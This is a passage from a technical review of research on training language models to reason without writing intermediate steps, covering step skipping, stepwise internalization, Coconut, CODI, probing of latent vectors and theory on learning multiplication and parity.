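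Llama 2 improved most clearly on OOD-easy addition, where it averaged only 1.49 steps after training. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round, which raised accuracy from 0.14% after the warm start to 14.36%. The model still failed on about 86% of these problems. Larger steps may have helped by letting it fit a long problem into a solution of familiar length. It had never written a solution with six or seven sums, but it could try to cover the same digits in one or two.

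#### The control for extra training

The mixture contains more examples than the original data, so the models in later rounds also receive more training. To check whether this alone explained the gains, Liu and colleagues trained models for longer on the first training set, with a similar number of updates. On addition, Llama 2's accuracy stayed at or near zero on both OOD sets after longer training, but reached 13.5% and 5.8% with the skipped solutions. On directions, longer training lowered OOD-hard accuracy to about 35%, compared with 56.2% for the mixture.

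The algebra result is harder to interpret. In this control experiment, Llama 2 scores 14.3% on the OOD-hard set after five rounds, compared with 4.5% and 2.4% for longer training on complete solutions. But in the main results, the same kind of model averages 8.10% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.26. None of those runs could have scored much above 9.5%, so the 14.3% must come from another run or a different set-up, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The gain in the main results over two rounds of ordinary training on complete solutions is only 0.16 points, so there is little evidence that skipping helped Llama 2 with the hardest algebra.

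The control also doesn't account for variety. Longer training repeats the same solutions, while the mixture gives the model new ways to solve the same problems. Liu and colleagues describe their method as a way to add diversity to the answers. Variety may matter, since Matsutani and colleagues' models often learned more from varied data than from repeated data. A stronger control would add new, equally varied solutions with no skipped steps. In the algebra task, for example, a program could write complete solutions that move the variables in a different order.

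#### Gains without shorter traces

Some results suggest that shorter traces were not what helped. On OOD-hard directions, Llama 2's accuracy first fell sharply and then recovered as its solutions grew longer again:

| Stage of training | Average steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 18.02 | 42.33% |
| Round 1 | 14.24 | 29.47% |
| Round 2 | 17.42 | 40.67% |
| Round 3 | 17.60 | 41.53% |
| Round 4 | 17.79 | 44.33% |
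| Round 5 | 19.49 | 51.80% |

From the first round to the fifth, accuracy rose whenever the number of steps did. The final model wrote about as many steps as the model trained only on complete solutions, which scored 42.00%, so the gain did not depend on shorter solutions overall. The average could have stayed the same because the model lost fewer steps by mistake but skipped more on purpose.

phi-3-mini shows something similar in addition. Unlike Llama 2, it could learn to shorten its additions from a cold start. After five rounds it reached 25.06% on the OOD-hard set, compared with 14.98% from a warm start. But the cold-start model still averaged 5.29 steps, hardly fewer than the 5.44 it began with, while the warm-start model averaged 2.59. The model that skipped less was therefore the more accurate one.

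Liu and colleagues also tested whether skipping carries over from one task to another. They gave phi-3-mini skipped solutions for two tasks but only complete ones for the third, and compared it with a model trained on complete solutions for all three. The number of steps on the third task barely changed. When that task was algebra, accuracy on OOD-easy problems rose from 44.5% to 56.9%. When it was addition, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 34.3% on OOD-easy problems, but fell from 4.2% to 2.4% on OOD-hard problems and from 100% to 95.7% on problems of familiar length. Training on skipped solutions can evidently change accuracy on a task where the model has not learned to skip.

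### Skipping in word problems

The three tasks have fixed procedures, and a program can write out every step. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. They treated problems with up to four annotated steps as familiar and longer ones as out of distribution.

| GSM8K test problems | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
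|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four steps | 4.23 | 4.08 | 79.89% | 78.43% |
| More than four steps | 6.5 | 5.77 | 61.33% | 60.44% |

After five rounds, the solutions were about 4% shorter on the familiar problems and 11% shorter on the longer ones, with no gain in accuracy. The set of longer problems had only 225 questions, and accuracy on it fell to 52.44% in the third round before recovering, so differences of a point or two mean little. Liu and colleagues found frequent mistakes in the intermediate steps when the model tried to skip steps, and suggest that many of these problems need the complete chain of reasoning.

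A word problem also requires the model to decide what to calculate next, whereas the rules of column addition fix the order of the steps. A model that merges two steps of a word problem has to make that decision and do the arithmetic without writing either down. This may be why the method removed so few steps, although the experiment does not separate the difficulty of choosing a calculation from that of doing it.

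## Removing the written steps gradually

Liu and colleagues kept complete solutions in the training data throughout, and their models still wrote most of the steps in word problems. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, deleted the written steps from the training data a few tokens at a time, until none were left and the model had to go straight from the question to the answer. They call this method stepwise internalization. Internalization is training that moves work from written steps into the network's hidden states (the vectors it computes in its layers).

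Stepwise internalization deletes tokens from a trace on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model has learned to do without them, whereas Liu and colleagues' method checks for right answers before it shortens a trace.

### The procedure

Each training example has a question x, a trace of m tokens z₁, …, zₘ and an answer y. Training begins with complete traces and minimizes

−log P(y, z₁, …, zₘ | x)

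This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The procedure then deletes tokens from the start of the trace. Once s tokens are gone, the loss is

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x)

The model now has to write token s + 1 of the original trace immediately after the question. When s reaches m, training continues on questions and answers alone.

The number of deleted tokens grows linearly:

s(t) = ⌊Δt/T⌋

In this formula, t counts the updates to the weights, T is the number of updates in one pass through the training data (an epoch), and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per epoch. The brackets mean rounding down. Deng and colleagues set Δ to 8. For multiplication, they trained on 808,000 problems in batches of 32, so the model got about 3,200 updates to adapt to each deletion. At that rate, removing a trace of 246 tokens takes about 31 epochs.

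Early runs were unstable for two reasons, and the researchers addressed each one. One was the optimizer, AdamW, which scales the change to each weight using a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Deleting a token changes the loss suddenly and makes those estimates out of date, so the researchers reset the optimizer whenever they removed another token.

The other cause was the jump in the loss itself. A model that fits the data perfectly with s tokens missing has had no practice with s + 1 missing. The researchers therefore sometimes deleted o extra tokens, choosing o at random with

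P(o) ∝ exp(−λo), for o = 0, 1, 2, …

With λ = 4, nothing extra is deleted about 98% of the time. In the other 2%, the model practises a later stage before the schedule reaches it. The paper calls this removal smoothing.

### Multiplying 12 by 34

Long multiplication splits 12 × 34 into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. Deng and colleagues write every number with its units digit first, which makes the digits easier to predict. The written steps are therefore 8 4 + 0 6 3, and the answer, 408, becomes 8 0 4.

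| Stage | Trace the model writes | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | Nothing |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | The units digit of 48 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | All of 48 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 48 and the plus sign |
| 4 | 6 3 | Also the units digit of 360 |
| 5 | 3 | Also the tens digit of 360 |
| 6 | None | Both products |

At stage 3, the model still writes 360 one digit at a time, but it has to supply 48 from its hidden states when it adds the two numbers. By stage 6, it has to supply both numbers from its hidden states. To write the middle digit of the answer, it has to add the 4 from 48 and the 6 from 360 to get 10, write only the 0, and carry the 1 to the next digit.

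A fully internalized model still spreads the multiplication over many forward passes. It runs one for each digit of the answer, and the product of two nine-digit numbers has up to 18 digits. Because it no longer writes any partial products, it does much more hidden computation for each digit of the answer than it did with a trace.

### Results on multiplication

The main experiments used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. The table compares three ways of training it, each tested on 1,000 problems per length.

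| Digits in each number | Tokens in full trace | Accuracy writing the trace | Accuracy after direct training | Accuracy after stepwise internalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

Direct training means fine-tuning on questions and answers with no traces at any point. It never worked on nine-digit numbers. On the same numbers, the internalized model was about 11 times faster than a model that wrote 246 tokens of working, and almost as accurate.

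As with Yao and colleagues' chains of facts, weights that solve the task existed, but gradient descent did not find them from questions and answers alone. Deleting the written steps gradually helps because each stage starts from weights that already solve a nearly identical problem.

#### How easily training fails

Deng and colleagues tested parts of the method on seven-digit multiplication. Even with the full method, accuracy briefly dropped to zero during training before recovering. None of the altered versions fully recovered:

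| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| No random extra deletions | Accuracy fell to zero after about 50 deletions and stayed there |
| No optimizer resets | Accuracy fell to zero after about 100 deletions and stayed there |
| 16 tokens deleted per epoch instead of 8 | Training did not converge |
| Tokens deleted from the end of the trace | Accuracy was much worse |

The researchers suspect that deleting from the end is harder because the last tokens depend on earlier ones. The model then has to compute the missing steps in the few positions between the remaining trace and the answer, whereas it can spread that computation over all the positions in the question when the beginning is missing.

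Success also depended on the random seed. In two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their seed, one model learned the task and the other failed once all the trace tokens were gone. Both runs deleted 8 tokens per epoch, the same rate as in the main experiments. The method can therefore achieve the 99% result, but a developer should not expect it from every run.

### Where internalization stops

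GPT-2 Small could not internalize the whole trace for 11-digit multiplication, and its accuracy was zero when it wrote none of the trace. But a version saved partway through training, which still wrote the end of the trace, solved over 70% of the problems and ran four times as fast as a model that wrote all of it.

We can estimate how much of the trace that model had internalized. The trace lengths in the table fit the formula 3n² + n − 6 for n-digit numbers, which gives 368 tokens for 11 digits. If running time is proportional to the number of tokens written, including the answer, a fourfold speed-up leaves about 75 tokens of trace. The model would then have internalized about four-fifths of the original trace.

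Models saved at different stages each have to do a known part of the calculation without writing it, so their accuracy directly measures how reliably they can do this. A developer can stop removing steps at the longest deletion that keeps accuracy acceptable.

Deng and colleagues attribute the failure at 11 digits to limited model capacity, but they also cite Ruoqi Shen and colleagues (2023), who trained a GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without intermediate steps, using training data that mixed shorter and longer problems. A network of this size can therefore handle more than 11 digits with different training.

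Changing the form of the trace did not help. Deng and colleagues tried one that adds the partial products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, instead of keeping a running total. The model reached 95% on nine digits and again failed on 11. The training limit may also have mattered, since the researchers stopped every experiment after 200 epochs or 24 hours, and deleting 368 tokens takes 46 epochs.

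### Results on word problems

Deng and colleagues also applied the method to GSM8K, the school math problems that Liu and colleagues used. They trained on about 378,000 problems, most of them written by GPT-4, with traces that contained only equations. The last column of the table gives the share of the accuracy gap between direct training and a full trace that internalization closed.

| Model | Full trace | Direct training | Stepwise internalization | Share of gap closed |
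|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B (7 billion parameters) | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

Internalization raised Mistral 7B's accuracy 13 points above direct training but left it 17 points below its accuracy with a trace. With a trace, Phi-3 was the most accurate of the four models, but internalization barely improved its accuracy over direct training, and Deng and colleagues do not explain why. The larger models closed less of the gap between direct training and training with a trace than the GPT-2 models did, so the multiplication results are a poor guide to results on bigger models and less regular problems.

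Each deletion also removed a much larger share of the reasoning for word problems, because the median training trace had only 19 tokens, compared with 246 for nine-digit multiplication. At 8 tokens per epoch, a 19-token trace disappears in less than two and a half epochs. A slower schedule might have helped Phi-3, but the researchers don't report testing one.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had less success with stepwise internalization, which they tested in *CODI*, a paper that presents a competing method. Llama 3.2 1B scored 19.0% on GSM8K after stepwise internalization, compared with 30.9% after direct training. When they used stepwise internalization to train GPT-2 on traces that included explanations in words, it scored 3.2%, compared with 19.1% after direct training. They attribute this low score to the longer traces, which require more stages. These results come from single runs by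 researchers who were not trying to perfect the method, but they are consistent with the instability that Deng and colleagues themselves reported.

### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to internalize a trace without shortening it. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the internal vectors of another model that wrote out its reasoning. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs or internal states.

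A teacher with L layers that writes T tokens of trace produces a grid of L × T vectors. The method uses one vector per layer, taken along the diagonal, from the bottom layer at the start of the trace to the top layer near its end. It then has three stages:

1. Train a student to answer the question when it has the teacher's selected vectors.
2. Train another network, the emulator, to predict those vectors from the question alone.
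3. Connect the emulator to the student and train them together to give the right answer.

The diagonal matters because its vectors come from across the whole reasoning trace. On four-digit multiplication, using the diagonal gave 100% accuracy on validation problems, compared with 29.9% when every vector came from the first trace token.

Word problems raised another difficulty because one problem can have several valid traces. One trace may begin with 30 + 25 and another with 25 + 30. An emulator that minimizes its average error will predict a vector halfway between the two, which matches neither. When the researchers let the emulator choose between alternatives instead of averaging them, GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy on GSM8K rose from 11.2% to 20.2%.

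Before the third stage, the researchers could translate the emulator's choices into words that resembled the teacher's steps. The third stage, joint training, raised GPT-2 Medium's validation accuracy from 9.4% to 21.9%, but the translated words no longer made sense. The training objective at that stage did not reward the emulator for staying close to the teacher's steps.

On five-digit multiplication, distillation reached 10% accuracy with the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small and 96% with the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium. Stepwise internalization later reached 95% with 12 layers, so the smaller model was deep enough for the task, although researchers had earlier suggested that it might not have enough layers for the intermediate calculations. Deng and colleagues (2024) point out that distillation put the reasoning into the vectors at a single position, whereas stepwise internalization can use every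 position in the question. A model can therefore fail to internalize a task because of the training method as well as the number of layers.

### Going straight to the answer

A simpler approach is to let a model reason at length, keep only its answers and train it to give them immediately. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this with several prompting methods that make a model do extra work before it answers. Psychologists call slow, deliberate thinking System 2 and fast, automatic thinking System 1.

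The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* describes how researchers ran a slow method on many examples, filtered the answers by criteria such as consistency, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They tested four slow methods on five types of task. In Rephrase and Respond, the model rewrites the question more clearly before answering, and in System 2 Attention, it rewrites the prompt to remove material that might bias it. After the fine-tuning, models could answer about as well without the rewriting, and with far fewer tokens.

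Yu and colleagues failed to distill chain-of-thought mathematical reasoning, and they suspect that some of these tasks are too complex to answer without intermediate steps. But their procedure removes the whole trace at once. Deng and colleagues found that direct training failed on multiplication problems that the same network could learn when the steps were removed gradually. The two groups used different models and tasks, so their results don't settle whether gradual removal would have worked on Yu and colleagues' mathematical tasks.

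### Replacing written steps with vectors

Some methods remove the words but keep part of the step-by-step computation. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). A Coconut model feeds its top-layer vector directly into the bottom layer for the next pass instead of turning it into a token. After a set number of these passes, the model returns to writing tokens.

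These vectors carry information from the top layer back to the bottom, as written tokens do, but they leave no text to read. A Coconut model with six vectors makes six passes in sequence, each building on the last, so its answers don't show how much the model can compute in a single pass.

Training follows a schedule like Deng and colleagues', but it removes whole steps instead of individual tokens. Stage k replaces the first k written steps with k × c vectors, where c is the number of vectors per step. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help the model predict that text but don't have to reproduce the missing steps. Training is slow because the model has to compute each vector before the next. With n vectors, it needs n + 1 forward passes per example, whereas ordinary fine-tuning processes all the tokens of a known text in one pass.

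Hao and colleagues tested several versions with GPT-2. ProsQA, their own test of logical search, requires a model to find a path through a network of statements such as "every yimpus is a boompus".

| Training method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full written trace | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Direct training | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0% | 98.2% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's schedule, no vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |
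| Coconut's schedule, pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's vectors, no schedule | 14.4% | 76.1% |

The vectors helped on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 10 points higher than pause tokens, which give a model extra positions to compute in but carry no results back to the bottom layer. This agrees with the earlier finding that a row of dots could not replace a written trace. The schedule was just as necessary, because vectors without it did no better than direct training.

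On ProsQA, by contrast, the gain over written traces seems to come mostly from the gradual schedule. Hao and colleagues argue that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, which lets the model search many paths before it commits to one. The model did spread its probability over several candidates when they made it switch back to words after its first vector. But models with no vectors at all scored almost as well as Coconut, and stepwise internalization scored slightly higher. Hao and colleagues also note that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on ProsQA.

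Larger models benefited less. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that, compared with training without a trace, Coconut raised GSM8K accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3 8B. These runs used one vector per step instead of two. Hao and colleagues suggest that more training on language may make it harder for a model to switch to reasoning in vectors.

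#### CODI

Shen and colleagues think that gradual schedules make models forget what they learned in earlier stages. Their method, CODI, trains a single model on two tasks at the same time. As a teacher, the model writes a full trace and then the answer. As a student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. The loss is a weighted sum:

L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_KD

The first two terms are the usual prediction losses. The third compares the hidden states of teacher and student at one position, the colon in "The answer is:", and penalizes the difference in every layer. By that point the teacher has processed its whole trace, so this term trains the student to reach a similar state from its six vectors.

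With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 44.1% for written traces. Without the third term, it scored 24.5%. The teacher's traces also had to omit their last step. When they included it, the teacher could copy the answer from that step, so the teacher's state at the colon held less of the reasoning and the student's accuracy fell to 31.7%.

CODI also did better than stepwise internalization on Llama 3.2 1B. It scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for a written trace and 30.9% for direct training. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies both CODI and Coconut to models of up to 4 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards. A later section covers what frontier models can do without a trace.

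### Which intermediate results the vectors hold

Researchers can sometimes turn vectors back into words. Shen and colleagues passed CODI's vectors through the part of the model that normally chooses the next token and looked at the five most likely tokens. Among problems the model solved, the intermediate results they found matched the reference solution 97.1% of the time with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three.

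*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines longer chains in a small three-layer CODI model. Each step multiplies the running value by a new input and adds 1, modulo 50. If the inputs are 7, 4 and 3, the intermediate value is 7 × 4 + 1 = 29, and the answer is 29 × 3 + 1 = 88, which is 38 modulo 50.

On chains of two steps, the researchers could read the intermediate value (29 in this example) from all six vectors. The model copied the last input, 3, directly to the position where it gives the answer and combined it there with the intermediate value.

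To check whether the model used these vectors, Liang and Pan changed an early input, which made the answer wrong, and then inserted hidden states from a run with the original input. Inserting them at the marker just before the first vector restored full accuracy at one layer, and inserting them at the first or second vector restored much of it. Inserting them at later vectors had no effect, although the intermediate value was readable there too, so a vector can contain a value and still have little influence on the answer.

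The model also kept both intermediate values on chains of three steps. On chains of four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable, even with 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 vectors did not make it keep more values.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information each step destroys. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 reduces 50 possible values to five, so most of what came before no longer affects the answer. Twenty-nine of the multipliers from 1 to 49 share a factor with 50 and therefore lose information. A model can often get the right answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the earlier ones.

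With a prime modulus such as 41, multiplying by any number from 1 to 40 loses no information, so the answer depends on the whole chain. On long chains, accuracy dropped sharply and the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Liang and Pan saw the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables. On long chains, the last intermediate value stayed readable when some tables gave different values the same output, but not when every table kept them distinct.

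## Why gradual removal works where direct training fails

A network can learn to answer multiplication problems directly if training gradually removes its written steps, while an identical network trained only on questions and answers usually fails. The network can represent the solution, so something must stop direct training from finding it.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the simplest case of this failure. They trained networks from scratch on 80,800 problems that multiply two four-digit numbers. Two layers were enough for stepwise internalization to work, with four attention heads in each. (An attention head is one of several units in a layer that separately gather information from earlier positions.)

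| Network | Training | Problems solved | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Stepwise internalization | 100% | 100% |
| 2 layers | Direct | About 1% | About 81% |
| 12 layers | Direct | About 1% | About 80% |

The answers have eight digits, so a network that gets 81% of the digits right typically makes one or two mistakes per problem. The directly trained network stopped improving after 13 passes through the data and was no better after 60.

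Direct training can do better in other conditions. It did with Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Small, which was pretrained and then trained on ten times as many problems, and Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%. But neither did as well as a two-layer model trained by gradual removal.

### What the middle digits depend on

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, and the digits of the answer as c₀, c₁, … . To find cₖ, add up every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k, then add the carry from the previous column. Bai and colleagues write this running sum as ĉₖ. Its last digit is cₖ, and the rest is the carry to the next column. For 12 × 34, the calculation is:

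| Answer digit | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| c₁ | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| c₂ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When the factors have four digits, c₀ depends on two input digits, c₁ on four, c₂ on six and c₃ on all eight. With direct training, the model learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, but never c₃ to c₆. The error on those four digits stopped falling even though no other errors remained, and the same happened with the 12-layer network. The model probably learned c₇ early because the leading digits of the two factors usually determine it.

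Bai and colleagues then compared what the two-layer networks had learned. They replaced one input digit at a time and recorded how much the network's scores for each answer digit changed. In the internalized network, the middle digits of the answer responded to the input digits they depend on, but in the directly trained one, some of these responses were missing. The researchers also tried to read the running sum from the second layer's vectors with a simple linear formula, which was much more accurate for the internalized network.

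### How the internalized network multiplies

In the first layer of the internalized network, each head attends to two digits, one from each factor, and the network stores the result in the vector at that position. In the second layer, the heads collect the required results from several positions.

To produce c₂, for example, the network needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and the products that determine the carry. It stores information about a₂b₀ at the position of b₀, and about a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂. It stores a₁b₀ and a₀b₁, which affect the carry, at the position of c₀, an answer digit it has already written. Second-layer heads then attend to all of these positions. The network therefore uses the tokens of the question and the early answer as scratch space, which fits Deng and colleagues' suggestion that an internalized model can spread its work over every position in the question.

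An attention head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors. With ten possible values for each digit, these averages form ten clusters of about ten points each, an arrangement called a Minkowski sum. A point's place in the arrangement identifies the pair of digits, and therefore their product.

The network also represents single digits in a way that suits arithmetic. Three of the main coordinates for a digit n are

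(−1)ⁿ, cos(2πn/5) and sin(2πn/5)

The first coordinate separates even digits from odd ones, and the other two give the remainder after division by 5. Together they identify the digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2. On a plot, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another parallel to it. Adding 10 to a number changes none of the three coordinates, which is useful when only the last digit of a sum matters. Bai and colleagues found no obvious such pattern in the directly trained network.

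### Training on the running sum

If direct training fails because the network never learns to compute the running sum, then teaching it the running sum should help. Bai and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the loss:

L = L_answer + λL_sum

L_answer is the usual prediction loss on the answer, and λ sets the weight of the new term, L_sum. L_sum is the average squared error when a linear formula predicts each ĉₖ from the output of a second-layer head. With this term added, the two-layer network solved 99% of the problems without training on any written traces.

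The developer still has to supply the running sum, which is an intermediate result, although Bai and colleagues describe their method as learning without supervision from a chain of thought. Their experiment shows that training the hidden states on the right intermediate value can replace the gradual schedule. This only works if someone knows which value the network needs, and they acknowledge that their extra term is specific to multiplication.

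Like the internalized network, the new network stored products at earlier positions, but one of its heads attended to all the digits needed for an answer digit at once. So the same architecture can learn more than one way to multiply, although direct training produced none of them.

### Does the difficulty come from the layout?

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, which are links between an answer digit and inputs far away in the text. Wei (2026) replies in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication doesn't inherently have these dependencies. Wei argues that they arise when the numbers are written in a line and a network has to process the whole line in a fixed number of layers. In long multiplication, each step uses only a couple of digits and a carry.

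To support this, Wei arranges two binary numbers as a grid in which the cell at (i, j) contains aᵢ × bⱼ. At every step, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where they add up and pass carries to the next row. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly, the learned rule multiplied every tested pair correctly, including pairs of 4,096-bit numbers.

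This result doesn't explain how to train a transformer to answer directly, because the task is much easier for Wei's network. The grid already contains all the partial products. During training, the network receives the correct next state of the grid after each step, and multiplying the longest numbers takes 4,106 steps. The grid works much like a written trace with very fine steps.

The layout alone was not enough either. Wei trained transformers on the same grid, and they learned to predict a single step perfectly. But their accuracy fell to zero when they had to apply the rule repeatedly to grids larger than those in training. Wei attributes this to attention, which spreads differently over larger grids. Bai and colleagues test numbers of the same length as those in training, while Wei tests longer ones, so the two studies measure different abilities. Wei's experiments cover only binary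 numbers, where carrying is simpler than in decimal.

The two accounts are compatible. A network that produces c₃ in two layers must combine eight digits, whether or not a different procedure could avoid this. Fine steps avoid it by giving the network fewer values to combine at a time.

### Why combining many inputs is hard to learn

Theorists study this difficulty with a simpler task called parity. The input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from examples which k to multiply.

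Suppose only the second and fourth numbers count. If we know only that the second is −1, the answer is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the same is true if we know only the fourth. When k numbers count, knowing k − 1 of them still leaves both answers equally likely.

*Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an interaction of order k as one in which k inputs must be considered together to predict a result, and no smaller subset of them carries any information about it. The digits of a product don't fit this definition exactly, because a single input sometimes carries information. For example, if a₀ is 0, then c₀ must be 0. But the resemblance is close enough to be useful, since direct training learned the digits that depend on two, four and six inputs and first failed at the one that depends on eight.

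Li and colleagues calculate how strongly gradient descent pushes a one-layer transformer towards the relevant inputs. At the start of training, the network spreads its attention evenly over the m positions in the context, so each input contributes 1/m to the average. A product of r inputs contributes about 1/m^r, and the useful part of the gradient is about the same size.

Chance correlations in the training data also contribute to the gradient. With N examples, their contribution is about 1/(m√N), ignoring constants and logarithms. The useful part is larger when

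1/m^r > 1/(m√N)

which is the same as

N > m^(2(r−1))

For a context of 20 positions, the requirements are:

| Interaction order | Size of the useful signal | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/400 | 400 |
| 3 | 1/8,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 1/160,000 | 64 million |

A longer context makes high orders even harder. Doubling the context to 40 positions multiplies the number of examples by 4 at order 2 and by 64 at order 4.

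A written trace keeps the order of each interaction low. To multiply four hidden inputs, the model can write the product of one pair, then the product of the other, and then multiply the two results. Each line combines only two numbers already in the text, so every interaction has order 2. If the training data omit the two pair products and the network has no other way to get them, the last line must combine all four inputs, which is an interaction of order 4. By this estimate, one coarse step needs 160,000 times as many examples as a fine one.

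These figures describe the start of training in a very simple network and are not predictions for a real one. Parity is hard because the relevant numbers are difficult to find with gradients, not because the examples contain too little information. Given little more than one example per input, a program can usually identify those numbers by solving a system of linear equations.

### Reducible and irreducible problems

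Leaving out a step doesn't always raise the interaction order. In an example from Li and colleagues, a full trace from "Louvre" to "Europe" might mention Paris and France, but "Louvre" alone is enough to predict "Europe", so the model can learn a direct association. They call such problems reducible. In an irreducible problem, such as parity, removing the intermediate results forces the model to use more inputs jointly.

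A chain of facts can't always be reduced. In Yao and colleagues' work, the questions varied the relations as well as the person, so the models had to combine Jennifer's name with both relations to find the teacher of her instructor.

Li and colleagues looked for the same distinction in existing datasets. They used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a set of words and an answer occur together than they would by chance. For each set of words, they asked how much information it gives about the answer beyond what it gives with one word removed:

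synergy(S) = PMI(S; y) − the highest PMI(S′; y)

Here y is the answer, and S′ is any version of S with one word missing. Larger sets of words added relatively little in questions that need general knowledge, such as those in the StrategyQA dataset, but continued to add a lot in mathematics problems, such as those in GSM8K. Li and colleagues use this to explain why models that reason without written steps do better on general-knowledge questions than on mathematics. The evidence is indirect, because we can't tell what a model has to compute from how often words occur together. The mathematics datasets also contained some simple correlations that a model could use as shortcuts.

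#### A test with ALiCoT

If the problem is that the omitted results are missing from the network, it should help to train the network to represent them. Li and colleagues' method, ALiCoT (Aligned Implicit Chain-of-Thought), replaces written steps with vectors and adds a loss that ties each vector to the step it replaces. For language models, this loss is

L_align = 1 − cos(cₛ, tₛ)

where cₛ is the vector that replaces step s, and tₛ is the model's hidden representation of the written step. The loss is zero when they point in the same direction.

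Li and colleagues first tried the idea on parity with 16 inputs, where the extra loss trains a classifier to recover the omitted value from the hidden state. As they removed more steps, a model without the extra loss took up to 314,000 updates to reach 100% accuracy, compared with at most 33,400 for a model with it.

They then created NatBool-DAG, a set of logic puzzles in story form. Each puzzle links true-or-false statements with AND, OR, XOR and NOT, and solving it takes three to ten steps. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models:

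| Method | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Written trace | – | 100% |
| Trainable vectors, no extra loss | 71.4% | 77.9% |
| Vectors fed back into the model, as in Coconut | 45.9% | – |
| ALiCoT | 83.9% | 95.0% |

ALiCoT and the trainable vectors without the extra loss were both about 54 times as fast as a written trace. The vectors fed back into the model did no better than guessing between true and false.

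The comparison supports training the hidden states on intermediate results, but it is weaker evidence for the theory of interaction order. Li and colleagues designed the puzzles to be irreducible, but many of the links are reducible. One false statement makes an AND false whatever the other statement is, whereas the result of an XOR always depends on both. The smaller model, trained without the extra loss, also scored 68.6% on three-step puzzles and 70.6% on ten-step ones, although the theory implies that such models should do much worse on longer puzzles.

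### Internalizing one level at a time

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can learn to solve parity without its trace in a reasonable amount of training, provided that training removes the steps in the right order. Li and colleagues' calculation seems to suggest that learning to do without the trace would take too much training.

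The argument starts from a negative result by Kim and Suzuki (2024) on parity problems where k, the number of relevant inputs, grows in proportion to the input length n. According to this result, a method that relies on limited-precision gradients and sees no intermediate results cannot do noticeably better than guessing unless the number of examples or updates grows faster than any power of n. Different sets of relevant inputs produce almost the same gradient, so the gradient hardly indicates which set is right.

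Huang and colleagues' method, Log-ICoT, organizes the calculation as a tree. The bottom level contains the k relevant inputs, the next level contains the products of pairs, and each further level combines two results from the level below. Take k = 8, and suppose the relevant inputs are

+1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1

The four pair products are −1, +1, +1 and −1. Multiplying these in pairs gives −1 and −1, and the final answer is +1. A full trace contains all seven results. The network has three layers, and training has three stages:

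| Stage | Intermediate results in the text | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four pair products and two products of four | Layer 1 learns to compute the pair products from the inputs |
| 2 | Two products of four | Layer 2 learns to compute the products of four from layer 1's pair products |
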